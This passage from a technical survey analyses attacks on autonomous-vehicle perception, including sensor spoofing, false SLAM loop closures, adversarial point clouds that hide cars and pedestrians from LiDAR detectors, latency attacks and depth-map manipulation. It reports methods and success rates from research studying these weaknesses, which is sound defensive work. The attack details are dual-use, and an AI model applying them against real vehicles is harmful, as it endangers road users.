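where f′ includes the response to inputs that are too strong or have the wrong frequency, and z is a different physical quantity altogether. Xiao and colleagues call weaknesses in f′ "out-of-range" and those in g "cross-field".

A bright light that saturates a camera is an out-of-range signal. Above a certain brightness, every pixel gives the same maximum value, and the differences that show an object's outline disappear. Sampling causes another out-of-range error. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second records a vibration of 1,001 hertz as one of 1 hertz, because each reading falls only slightly later in the wave's cycle than the one before. Sound that shakes the tiny vibrating parts of a gyroscope is a cross-field signal, and so is a radio wave that a sensor's wiring picks up as an antenna would.

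Several such effects can combine. *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a sensor as a "chain of blind trust", in which each component transforms the signal from the one before and treats it as valid. In this model, an attacker can add noise at any stage, and an attack is possible in theory whenever its steps form an unbroken chain from the outside world to the output. Blocking one step is enough to stop it.

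The effect of false data on a vehicle depends on what the sensor measures. Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers are immune to most false gyroscope oscillations faster than about 5 hertz. But a gyroscope measures the rate of rotation, which the software adds up over time to obtain a heading, so a steady false rate of 1 degree per second produces an error of 60 degrees after a minute if nothing corrects it.

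The framework excludes LiDAR spoofing, because its signals are of the kind the sensor is designed to detect, and printed patterns or objects, because the camera records them correctly. It also lists weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. Heat, for example, alters the behaviour of many circuits, but Xiao and colleagues found no attack that uses it, since heat is hard to transmit quickly over a distance.

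### Geometry: repeating patterns in stereo images

A stereo camera can record both images perfectly and still give the wrong depth, partly because small errors in disparity cause large depth errors at long range. Depth is calculated as Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object at 15 metres has a disparity of 20 pixels. An error of one pixel, from 20 to 19, moves it to 15.8 metres. At 60 metres the disparity is only 5 pixels, and the same error moves the object to 75 metres. With LiDAR, a given timing error shifts a point by the same distance at any range.

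Repeating patterns cause much larger errors in disparity. For a pixel x in the left image, the software looks for the disparity d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d), a measure of how much the pixel differs from pixel x − d in the right image. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then, as Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for every whole number n. Moving along by one full period finds the same pattern again, so the cost has several equally low points.

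Suppose the object at 15 metres has a pattern with a period of 10 pixels. The correct disparity is 20 pixels, but disparities of 30 and 10 fit equally well and correspond to depths of 10 and 30 metres. Ordinary railings with a bar every 15 centimetres have this period at that distance. As the vehicle approaches, the disparity and the period grow together, so the false matches stay at two-thirds and twice the true distance. The error can therefore persist from frame to frame.

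Ambiguity makes an error possible but doesn't guarantee one. Only the correct match fits at the pattern's edges, and modern stereo networks use each pixel's surroundings as well as the pixel itself. When Xing and colleagues placed a plain repeating patch 7 metres away in a driving scene, the network RAFT-Stereo estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. They concluded that simple repetition creates too little ambiguity in a small patch, and then tested more elaborate patterns.

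### Geometry: corridors and open fields

LiDAR odometry estimates motion by sliding and turning each new scan until it fits the previous one or a map. Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl (2026), in *LiLi*, give the standard cost that the software minimises:

C(R, t) = Σ (nᵢ · (Rpᵢ + t − qᵢ))²

Here R is a rotation and t a shift, pᵢ is a point in the new scan, qᵢ its counterpart in the old one, and nᵢ the direction that the surface at qᵢ faces. The formula measures only the distance at right angles to the surface. In a straight corridor, the walls, floor and ceiling all face at right angles to the direction of travel, so sliding the scan along the corridor changes none of the terms. The data therefore determine the vehicle's distance from each wall but not its position along the corridor. In the middle of a flat field, a scan can slide in any horizontal direction, or turn on the spot, and still fit.

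Real corridors usually contain a few features, such as door frames, that weakly fix the vehicle's position along the corridor, so a few false points can shift the estimate considerably. Suppose ten points on a door frame determine this position, and five false points all place the vehicle 1 metre too far forward. If all the points have equal weight, least squares averages the positions they imply, and the estimate moves by 33 centimetres. In a street where 1,000 points fix the position in that direction, the same five false points move it by half a centimetre.

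Software can detect this condition. *SA-LIVO* (2026) describes the common approach, which examines the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. In a corridor or tunnel, this matrix becomes nearly singular, meaning the cost hardly changes in at least one direction. The software then rejects or restricts the update in that direction. Hulchuk and colleagues instead disturb the solution slightly, repeat the fit and check whether it returns to the same place. Their method completed a 430-metre round trip through a tunnel on which the matrix method failed.

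When the LiDAR estimate becomes less certain in some direction, the software relies more on other sensors. Sensor fusion typically weights each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty. If LiDAR matching is accurate to 0.1 metres and satellite positioning to 1 metre, satellite positioning has about 1% of the weight, and a false satellite position 5 metres away moves the result by 5 centimetres. If the LiDAR's uncertainty rises to 2 metres, satellite positioning has 80% of the weight, and the same false position moves the result by 4 metres. Xiao and colleagues cite a study by Shen and others that found this effect in a fusion system for autonomous driving, where a false satellite signal could dominate the result when the LiDAR and inertial estimates were both uncertain.

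### Geometry: false loop closures

SLAM software stores the journey as a graph in which each node is a pose and each link is a measured relation between two poses. The links come from odometry or from recognising a place visited earlier, which is called a loop closure. The software looks for the poses that minimise the weighted sum of squared disagreements with all the links. Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026) note in *TACO* that a single false loop closure can invalidate the estimated path.

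A small example shows why. A robot drives ten steps of 1 metre in a straight line. Its software then mistakes the end point for the start and adds a link claiming that the total displacement is zero, with the same weight as each step. If uᵢ is the estimated length of step i, the software minimises

(u₁ − 1)² + … + (u₁₀ − 1)² + (u₁ + … + u₁₀)²

All the steps have the same length u by symmetry, so the objective is 10(u − 1)² + 100u². Setting its derivative to zero gives u = 1/11. Each step shrinks from 1 metre to about 9 centimetres, and the whole path shrinks from 10 metres to about 0.91 metres.

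The false loop closure outweighs ten correct odometry steps because the errors are squared. Leaving the path at 10 metres would give one error of 10 metres, or 100 when squared. The shrunken path has eleven errors of 0.91 metres each, and their squares add up to only 9.1. Good weights reduce the distortion; if each odometry step had 100 times the weight of the loop closure, the path would shrink only to 9.1 metres.

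The usual remedy is a robust estimator, one kind of which limits the penalty for any single disagreement. If the false link's penalty is capped at 1, the correct path has a total penalty of 1 and the shrunken path still has 9.1, so the correct path is the better fit. However, the false link's error on the shrunken path is only 0.91 metres, which is below the limit, so every small change from there makes the fit worse. A program that starts its search at the shrunken path therefore stays there. Olivastri and colleagues describe this sensitivity to the starting point as a general weakness of such estimators.

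Other methods let the software switch off individual loop closures, or look for the largest set of measurements that agree with one another. TACO combines these two ideas. In tests where up to half of the loop closures were false, it succeeded in more than 90% of two-dimensional cases and 83% of three-dimensional ones. It assumes that odometry contains no gross errors and that most loop closures are true. These assumptions are sensible when false closures come from places that happen to look alike, but an attacker might break them by also disturbing the odometry or by causing many false closures that all agree.

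Mathematical guarantees also depend on such conditions. *Outlier-Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) divides existing methods into fast ones without guarantees and provably robust ones whose running time grows exponentially. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) derives conditions on the true measurements under which an estimate must be close to the truth. When false measurements far outnumber true ones, a sound algorithm has to return several estimates, and only one of them is guaranteed to be close.

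### Single images: depth from learned cues

A single image could show either a small, near scene or a large, distant one, so estimating depth from it has no unique answer, and a depth network has to rely on learned cues.

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list the cues that people use: position in the image, overlap, fineness of texture, converging lines, apparent size, shading, blur and haze. They expected only two of them to matter in the KITTI driving dataset. One is apparent size. An object of known height H that covers h pixels is at a distance

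Z = fH / h

The other is the position of the point where the object meets the ground. If the camera is at height Y and looks straight ahead over flat ground, and the contact point lies y pixels below the horizon, then

Z = fY / y

To find out which cue the network MonoDepth had learned to use for estimating distance, researchers cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others at simulated distances of up to three times the original. MonoDepth estimated the distance well when they changed both the size and position of the cars, and slightly overestimated it when they changed only the position. Changing only the size had no effect on its estimate.

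A network that estimates depth from an object's position in the image must account for camera tilt. MonoDepth corrected for only part of it. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped images to simulate a camera pitched by 2 or 3 degrees, the horizon in the depth map moved by about 71% of the true amount. MonoDepth also needed a clear edge at the bottom of an object to detect it. A refrigerator and a dog pasted onto the road were missing from the depth map until the researchers added a shadow underneath, and even then the refrigerator appeared only in part. For a car, the bottom and side edges alone were almost enough for detection.

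In this formula, a small shift in that edge can change the calculated distance by several metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a contact point 75 pixels below the horizon gives a distance of 20 metres. If a marking or a shadow makes the contact point appear 15 pixels higher, the calculated distance becomes 25 metres, although the rest of the object looks the same.

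These experiments used one network and one dataset, so they don't establish which cues newer models use. *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) found that networks could infer depth from a sparse set of pixels almost as accurately as from the whole image, and that they used some edges but not others. *DepthCues* (2024) tests large pretrained models on six cues. Whatever cues a model uses, scale remains ambiguous, which fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that most failures of recent metric models are errors of scale alone.

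### NeRF: a good picture with the wrong shape

Many photographs of the same scene remove much of this ambiguity, but not all of it. A NeRF assigns every position a density, which represents how solid the scene is there, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction, since a shiny car looks different from each side. Training compares only colours. *Learning Neural Radiance Fields from Multi-View Geometry* (2022) points out that nothing in the process constrains the geometry directly.

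When three cameras face a wall with red, white and blue stripes, a model can wrongly place a solid point in front of the wall and still match all three photographs perfectly. The point lies where one line of sight from each camera crosses, and the three lines lead to stripes of different colours. The model gives the point the colour of the stripe behind it as seen from each camera, so it looks red from the first, white from the second and blue from the third. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) illustrates the problem with a similar case, in which one wrong point replaces three real ones.

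*NeRF++* (2020) extends the argument to whole scenes. For any wrong shape, even a plain sphere, some set of direction-dependent colours reproduces every training photograph exactly, though new viewpoints would usually expose the error. NeRFs mostly avoid such solutions in practice. *NeRF++* suggests this is because a wrong shape needs colours that change very rapidly with direction, which the network's limited capacity makes difficult to represent. This limit does not rule out wrong shapes, and errors remain on surfaces whose colour actually varies with direction. *Geometry Regularization for Vanilla NeRF via Self-Supervised Cross-Ray Consistency* (2026) still treats the ambiguity as a problem that needs additional constraints. The same argument applies to 3DGS because its blobs usually have direction-dependent colours too.

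When a vehicle uses such a model as a map, a close match with the training photographs is therefore weak evidence that walls and obstacles are in the right place. Someone who altered those photographs could in principle distort the model's shape while keeping the match close.

### Learned models: how a few points can decide the output

PointNet, which keeps only the largest value of each feature, shows most clearly how a learned model can depend on a small part of its input. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, write the network as

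f(S) = γ(u(S)), where uₖ(S) = max hₖ(x) over all points x in S

Here S is the point cloud, hₖ(x) is the value of the kth of K features at point x, and γ is the final stage that assigns the class.

Qi and colleagues prove that every cloud S has a critical set C, with at most K points, and a larger set N such that

f(T) = f(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ N

To prove this, let C contain, for each feature, one point that reaches the maximum. C then has at most K points. Let N contain all possible points whose features do not exceed these maxima. Any cloud that contains C and stays within N has the same maxima, and so the same output.

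Take a cloud of four points and a network with two features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The maxima are 0.9 and 0.8, and the critical points are A and B. Deleting C and D changes neither maximum, but deleting A lowers the first to 0.5. Adding a point with features 0.7 and 0.7 has no effect, but adding one with features 0.2 and 1.5 nearly doubles the second maximum, however many other points there are. Moving a point is equivalent to deleting it and adding it elsewhere, so C can move without changing the output until one of its features exceeds a maximum, while moving A may change the output immediately.

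The theorem thus explains why the network is both robust and fragile. Qi and colleagues found that removing half of the points from ModelNet40 objects lowered accuracy by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. In a similar test, the accuracy of VoxNet, a network that divides space into cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. But neither test removed points based on their effect on the output. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can calculate which points are critical and target them.

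The bound is weak for the standard network, where K and the number of input points are both 1,024, so the theorem would allow every point to be critical. The evidence that fewer points matter comes from experiments, in which the critical points roughly traced the object's skeleton. A change in the maxima also doesn't necessarily change the class, since γ may assign the same label to both sets of values. The theorem in this form covers only PointNet's core. The full version first aligns the cloud using a small network whose output depends on all the points, so deleting one point can alter the features of the others.

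Networks that process images can fail in the opposite way, through many tiny changes instead of a few large ones. For small changes δᵢ to the pixels, the output changes by roughly

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

where wᵢ is the output's sensitivity to pixel i. Random noise has mixed signs, and most of these terms cancel. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose every sign so that the terms add up. If all n sensitivities have the same size, the designed change has about √n times the effect of typical noise of the same strength. A KITTI image has about 466,000 pixels, which makes the factor roughly 680. This is why a model can tolerate sensor noise and still fail under an equally faint attack. The calculation assumes control over every pixel, which a digital attacker may have and a printed pattern does not provide. Certified defences work in the other direction, by proving that no change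 below a certain size can alter the output.

### From possible errors to attacks

Theory shows that these errors exist and what form they take. A delayed echo can shift a point by any distance, whereas a repeating pattern can produce only certain depths. In a corridor, the estimated position shifts mainly along the walls, and a false loop closure bends or shrinks the whole estimated path. The calculations assume that the attacker's signal or object has exactly the required properties, so experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can cause such an error in a moving vehicle.

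A radar registers a false chirp as a real object if the chirp matches the radar's own. According to Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, the attacker must estimate the chirp's sweep, timing and frequency very accurately while correcting for clock errors and the movement of both vehicles. They call this difficult with ordinary equipment, and they verified their methods only in simulation.

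The effectiveness of an attack on LiDAR depends on the device and the attacker's goal. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on LiDAR SLAM, assumes that the attacker knows the scan pattern and predicts that the attack will be less effective against newer LiDARs with random pulse timing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* cites evidence that neither random timing nor fingerprinting reliably prevents a LiDAR from missing pedestrians. Both can be true because placing a false object at a chosen distance requires precise timing, while hiding a real one may require only enough false light to mask its echo.

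## Digital experiments on point clouds: classifiers, detectors and trackers

Digital experiments on point clouds show how sensitive a neural network is to changes in the points, including changes that no LiDAR could record. The early experiments, from 2018 onwards, mostly tested classifiers.

### Moving, adding and deleting points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet with 250 objects from the ModelNet40 dataset. Each object had 1,024 points and fitted into a ball of radius 1. The attacks were white-box and targeted, meaning that the researchers tried to obtain a particular wrong class. They tried nine wrong classes for each object, 2,250 attempts in all, and searched for the altered cloud x′ that minimised

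f(x′) + λD(x, x′)

Here f falls to zero once the wrong class has the highest score, D is the size of the change from the original cloud x, and λ sets the balance between f and D.

Moving the existing points succeeded every time. The average change was equivalent to moving every point by about 1% of the object's radius. Adding points also succeeded every time and took an average of 51 or 88 new points, depending on how the researchers measured the change. When the new points had to form compact clusters, three clusters succeeded in 99.3% of attempts and one cluster in 78.8%. The single cluster was also conspicuous because it measured more than a quarter of the ball's diameter.

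Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, deleted points instead. A point is either present or absent, so there is no gradient to show which deletion would do most harm. The researchers therefore calculated what would happen if a point moved towards the object's centre, where it reveals little about the shape. Each point's score is

s = −r² ∂L/∂r

where r is its distance from the centre and L the classification error. A high score means that the error grows quickly as the point moves inwards. The researchers deleted the five highest-scoring points, recalculated the scores and repeated the procedure until 200 of the 1,024 points were gone.

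| Network | Accuracy with up to 200 random deletions | Accuracy after 200 chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN, which also compares each point with its neighbours | 89–91% | 64.2% |

Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting points chosen from PointNet's critical points, the ones that determine its output. The most effective of these methods reduced accuracy only to 58.1%, so the scores were a better guide to which points mattered. Some of the errors were reasonable, though, because the deleted points often formed a whole part, such as the base of a lamp, and people also mistook some of the remaining shapes for other objects.

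In an example from *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020), PointNet misclassified an object after a change to only 15 of its 1,024 points.

### Measuring the size of a change

Xiang and colleagues used three measures that became standard. For an original cloud S and an altered cloud S′, they are

L2 = √( Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖² )

Hausdorff = the largest value, over all points y in S′, of min ‖x − y‖²

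Chamfer = the average value, over all points y in S′, of min ‖x − y‖²

where each minimum is over all points x in S. L2 compares each point with its own earlier position, so it requires the same number of points in both clouds. The other two compare each point in the new cloud with the nearest original point. Some later studies define them slightly differently.

Suppose one point in a cloud of 1,000 moves 0.3 away from the surface, while in another cloud of 1,000, 100 points each move 0.03 away. L2 is 0.3 and the Chamfer measure is 0.00009 in both cases, but the Hausdorff measure is 100 times larger for the first cloud. Sliding a point along the surface increases L2 but barely changes the other two measures, because the point ends up near another original point. Deleting points leaves the Chamfer and Hausdorff measures at zero because the remaining points haven't moved, so studies of deletion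 count the missing points instead.

Many later studies limit how far any one point may move, and success depends heavily on that limit. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, tested Xiang and colleagues' attack on PointNet under several limits. It succeeded 73% of the time when points could move up to 0.05, and 24% when they could move up to 0.02. Liu and Hu's own attack, which moves points only at right angles to the surface, succeeded every time at the 0.02 limit.

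Comparing the size of perturbations between studies takes some care. In Liu and Hu's comparison, the L2, Hausdorff and Chamfer values for Xiang and colleagues' attack on PointNet each match the average for a different attack in the original study, so they probably don't describe a single set of altered clouds.

### The same attacks on other networks

Success rates near 100% were measured on the network the attack was designed against. When Xiang and colleagues gave the clouds with moved points to other networks, PointNet++ misclassified 3.9% of them and DGCNN 1.9%, even though any wrong class now counted as a success. A second PointNet, which differed only in the random values its training started from, misclassified just 5.5%. The attack had evidently exploited accidental details of one trained network. Clusters transferred better, with 48.3% success on the second PointNet and 16.9% on DGCNN,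 but they are much easier to notice.

To make attacks transfer between networks, *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a point cloud and rebuilds it. Rebuilding tends to remove unusual details. The attack has to mislead the classifier both before and after this step, so it relies less on details that matter only to one network. An attack designed on DGCNN succeeded 94.8% of the time on DGCNN, 19.6% on PointNet, and 46.0% and 64.4% on two versions of PointNet++.

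When Hamdi and colleagues let each point's coordinates change by up to 0.45 instead of 0.18, transfer from PointNet to the other networks fell slightly, from 20.4–27.6% to 18.0–26.8%.

Some of the lower transfer rates are close to the networks' ordinary error rates. The four networks in the AdvPC study misclassified between 6.3% and 8.5% of unaltered objects. In the same study, Xiang and colleagues' attack, designed on PointNet, had transfer rates of 6.8% to 10.4%, so it may have caused few of those errors.

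Liu and Hu avoided this difficulty by choosing objects that the networks classified correctly. Their basic attack, designed on PointNet, succeeded against four other networks on 4.2% to 14.6% of clouds. They then added a transformation that shifts, rotates and shears the cloud. They trained it to undo the attack while designing the attack to withstand it. The success rate against the other networks rose to between 41.4% and 54.6%.

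The same transformation raised the transfer rate of a much simpler attack from 4.0% to 38.3% on PointNet++, which suggests that the transformation accounts for most of the improvement. Liu and Hu attribute low transfer to overfitting, in which the search finds a change that suits one network's decision boundary but has little effect on another's. A change that still works after many deformations is more likely to alter features that several networks use.

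### Queries, and what different networks share

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, ranked each cloud's points by how much a small slide along the surface would affect a network's output, then compared the rankings across networks. The most sensitive 30% of points for one network overlapped by an average of 75.8% with those for another, compared with 30% for a random choice. But the gradients, which also give the direction of the most harmful movement, had little overlap. An attack transferred from one network to another may therefore select sensitive points but move them in the wrong direction.

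An attacker who doesn't know which way to move a point can find out by querying the target. Huang and colleagues used DGCNN to decide which points to move, then tried each movement forwards and backwards on the target and kept it if the target's confidence in the correct class fell. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of clouds against PointNet++, with an average of 417 queries. Against four other networks, it succeeded on at least 99.9% of clouds, with averages of 30 to 102 queries. A search without DGCNN's ranking needed an average of 684 queries against PointNet++.

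| Attack | Success on the network used for design | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, moving points, from PointNet | 100% (chosen class) | 1.9–3.9% (any wrong class) |
| AdvPC, from DGCNN | 94.8% | 19.6–64.4% |
| Liu and Hu, from DGCNN, without transformation | 100% | 15.8–29.9% |
| Liu and Hu, from DGCNN, with transformation | 100% | 62.1–76.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, with queries, ranking from DGCNN | 99.9% (separate white-box attack) | 95.8–100% |

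The rows show how much success changes with access, but they can't be used to rank the attacks because the limits differ. In Huang and colleagues' query tests, for example, each step moved a point by 0.32, twice the largest movement allowed in their white-box tests. Smaller steps required more queries. The query attack also requires the target to return a confidence for each class, and the researchers note that a self-driving system can resist such an attack by keeping its outputs private.

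### Results from 2025 and 2026

White-box attacks on standard classifiers now routinely succeed, and recent work concentrates on making attacks transfer to other networks and survive defences. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) repeated Xiang and colleagues' attack on two other object datasets. The attack succeeded on almost every point cloud against the network used to design it, but on only roughly 0% to 3% against other networks. The study also tests transfer to newer networks, including Point Transformer and Mamba3D.

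Transfer between older networks is still difficult. Attacks from *Topo-ADV* (2026), which changes a shape's topology (features such as holes and separate parts), succeeded 21.2% of the time on PointNet when designed on DGCNN, compared with 19.6% for AdvPC (2019). In the opposite direction, the rates were 22.9% for Topo-ADV and 22.4% for AdvPC. Liu and Hu report higher rates of 67.1% and 42.2% for the same pair of networks, but these come from a different test and can't be used to rank the methods. Adversarial training makes transfer harder still, and *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) reports only modest success against models trained that way.

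### From loose points to laser rays

Even an attack that always fools a classifier may require a point cloud that a LiDAR cannot produce. Delaying an echo can only move a point along its ray. Huang and colleagues move points sideways, which on a surface facing the sensor is at right angles to any movement a false echo could cause. The attacks also move points on an object's far side, where a LiDAR records none.

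The required precision is another obstacle. For a car 4.8 metres long, 1% of the radius is about 2.4 centimetres, or 0.16 nanoseconds of echo timing, and each point needs a different movement. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) cites physical tests in which false points had position errors of about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans. These errors are several times larger than the movements such an attack needs.

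### Why detectors are different

A 3D object detector searches a whole scene and proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a confidence score. It discards boxes that score below a threshold, then keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group, a step called non-maximum suppression.

To hide a car, an attacker has to push every candidate box that would reveal it below the detector's confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three boxes around the car have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the attacker reduces only the first to 0.1, the detector still finds the car from the second. Making the detector report a car that isn't there only requires pushing one false box above the threshold.

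Searching for a harmful change is also harder. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that the processing before the network includes steps without usable gradients. A typical example is assigning points to grid cells, where a small movement either leaves a point in the same cell or moves it abruptly into the next.

Success also means something different for detectors. Benchmarks usually count a car as found only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 0.7 of the volume they cover together. If a box of the right size is shifted 71 centimetres along a 4-metre car, the overlap falls just below 0.7 and the result counts as a miss, although the vehicle would still have detected an obstacle almost in the right place.

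### Hiding objects by moving points along rays

In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack that moves points only along the sensor's rays. Many LiDARs record only the strongest echo in each direction, so a strong false echo from farther away replaces the genuine point. The researchers reproduced this effect in 3,769 scenes from KITTI by randomly choosing up to 200 points on an object and moving each one farther from the sensor. The attack is black-box and needs no queries.

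They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The results below are for objects of moderate difficulty.

| Object | PointRCNN, unaltered | PointRCNN, 200 points | Point-GNN, unaltered | Point-GNN, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 78.6 | 31.1 | 88.8 | 28.0 |
| Pedestrian | 54.9 | 19.0 | 70.3 | 26.6 |
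| Cyclist | 56.3 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 3.7 |

Pedestrians and cyclists have fewer points than cars, so the same budget removes a larger share of them. Hau and colleagues suggest that detection of cyclists also worsened because they are less common in the dataset. Ten moved points had almost no effect on Point-GNN's score for pedestrians, but lowered PointRCNN's from 54.9 to 43.0.

The attack was weaker against objects close to the car, which have many more points and leave the least time to brake. It assumes the attacker knows where the object's points are in the victim's scan and can choose which ones to replace. Hau and colleagues took the limit of 200 points from earlier spoofing work, but left a physical test of their own attack to future research.

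### The explainability-aware frustum attack

You et al. asked whether some parts of an object matter more to a detector than others. Their attack removes or shifts all of an object's points in selected frustums, which here are one-degree-wide wedges of space that spread out from the LiDAR. It differs from the frustum attack on camera-LiDAR fusion, which adds false points.

The researchers chose the frustums using integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to its input over a series of steps. Here, the steps move the object's points out from a reference position to their true places. The researchers combined the results from thousands of scenes into one map for each type of object. An attacker can calculate this universal map once and reuse it on new scenes. For nearby cars, the most important areas were mostly along the edges of the box.

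The experiments tested two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, on the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. For cars 5 to 8 metres away in nuScenes, the guided attack hid 96.6% of targets by altering 20 frustums. Software versions of two existing attacks, which altered the centre of the object without using the map, hid 78.3% and 73.5%. The guided attack matched them with only 10 frustums on nuScenes and 15 on KITTI.

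These changes are large compared with those in the classifier studies. The guided attack hid every KITTI car from PointPillars by altering 30 frustums, while choosing frustums at random required altering all 50 in the region around the car. Altering three frustums hid 97.0% of pedestrians up to 20 metres away, but three frustums span three degrees, which at 10 metres is 52 centimetres, roughly a person's width. Altering five hid 94.5% of cars at about 25 metres, where they span 2.2 metres, more than the width of most cars seen from behind. At longer distances, the attack may hide an object simply by removing nearly all of it from the point cloud.

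The attack transferred much better than attacks on classifiers did. With 30 frustums, a map made with PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, while SECOND's own map hid 88.1%. With 20 frustums, a map made from KITTI hid 96.6% of cars in nuScenes. These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that networks are sensitive in similar places. The attacker only has to know where to remove points, not how to move each one precisely.

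You et al. describe their attacker as black-box, with access to the detector's confidence scores but not its parameters. However, making a map requires gradients, and therefore full access to some detector. When that detector is the one under attack, "white-box" is the more accurate label, so the transfer figures are better evidence of what an outsider could do.

The researchers also simulated some physical limits. The attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time with aiming errors as large as those in earlier physical tests. They then reduced the share of points removed to match published measurements at different driving speeds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the guided attack hid 92.7% of pedestrians, compared with 67.4% for an existing attack that does not use the map. These limits make the simulation more realistic, but it still assumes that a device can select the right frustums on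 a moving object. The researchers say they did not aim to reproduce a particular device.

They also compared using their map to choose points with Hau and colleagues' random selection. With 1,200 altered points, six times the limit in the original study, the map-guided attack hid 91.1% of cars on KITTI, over 37 percentage points more than the random one.

### Do newer detectors resist better?

Accuracy on benchmarks has improved faster than resistance to attack. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) adapted three kinds of attack to detectors and tested them on KITTI and Waymo, another driving dataset. A later comparison, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that recent models were as vulnerable as older ones. Large detectors that divide space into small cubes were more vulnerable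 to moved points than those that use vertical columns. Detectors that don't start from preset box shapes also did poorly.

### Attacks on running time

The many candidate boxes create another weakness because they take time to process. If non-maximum suppression compares every pair, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes require 499,500. A detector can therefore produce a correct answer too late for the vehicle to use it.

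The SlowLiDAR attack is designed to cause such delays. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), it replaces the steps that have no gradients with smooth approximations, then searches for small changes to the point cloud that increase running time. It significantly slowed six widely used LiDAR detection pipelines, but only in digital tests. How much a delay matters also depends on the vehicle's computer and on how the software handles late results.

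The same survey describes CP-Freezer, which targets vehicles that share sensor data by radio. The attacker sends altered data as one of the participants, so the attack doesn't need a laser to produce the points. On a vehicle testbed, CP-Freezer increased the total delay more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 42 metres in 3 seconds.

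### Trackers

Some 3D trackers follow one chosen object through a sequence of scans. They typically compare its earlier appearance with the points near its last estimated position, so a large error in one scan can make the tracker search the wrong area in the next. Trackers that instead link a detector's boxes across scans can discard a false detection that lasts only one scan.

*Adversarial Attacks on LiDAR-Based Tracking Across Road Users* (2024) uses one tracker to design changes to the point cloud, then applies them to other trackers, focusing on the points that belong to the target. Trackers calculate a target's position in different ways, so a change that misleads one may not affect another. The study nevertheless found current trackers vulnerable to digital attacks. A physical attacker would have to produce suitable points in scan after scan while the target and the vehicle moved and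 the angle between them changed.

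## Digital experiments on depth, pose, SLAM and learned scene models

Camera images are easier to alter digitally than point clouds. Every pixel has a value, and a slightly different value would also be a possible measurement, so most digital attacks on camera systems add faint noise to the whole image. Depth and pose networks output distances and angles, so researchers usually report how much an attack changes the output instead of how often it changes a label.

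### Depth from one image

Wong, Cicek and Soatto tried to make a depth network output a scene of their choice. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020), they first specified a target depth map dᵗ for an image x, then searched for noise v that minimised

|f(x + v) − dᵗ| / dᵗ

where f is the network. They limited the change to any pixel to between 0.2% and 2% of the brightness range. The attack was white-box and mainly targeted Monodepth2, a network that predicts depth in metres, on 200 street scenes from KITTI.

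With the 2% limit, the attack made the whole scene appear 10% closer or farther, and the network's output differed from the target by less than about 0.5%. To erase a pedestrian or a car, the researchers filled its outline in the target map with depths interpolated from the surroundings, and the network's output then showed an open road. They also made objects appear to shift sideways and cars appear to float in the air.

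Noise restricted to an object's pixels erased some objects completely but only the outer parts of others. Parts of the object still disappeared when the noise was only outside it. The network evidently uses distant areas of the image to estimate depth at a given point, so an attacker may not have to touch the object.

Some targets were much harder to reach. When the researchers tried to move only people or traffic signs by 10%, the remaining error was about 6%, compared with 1% for vehicles and vegetation. Trying to turn the depth map upside down left an error of about 15%, and cars and road often stayed at the bottom. The network also placed near surfaces at the bottom when given upside-down photographs. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that such networks rely on an object's vertical position. An indoor network, trained on more varied scenes, did not have this bias.

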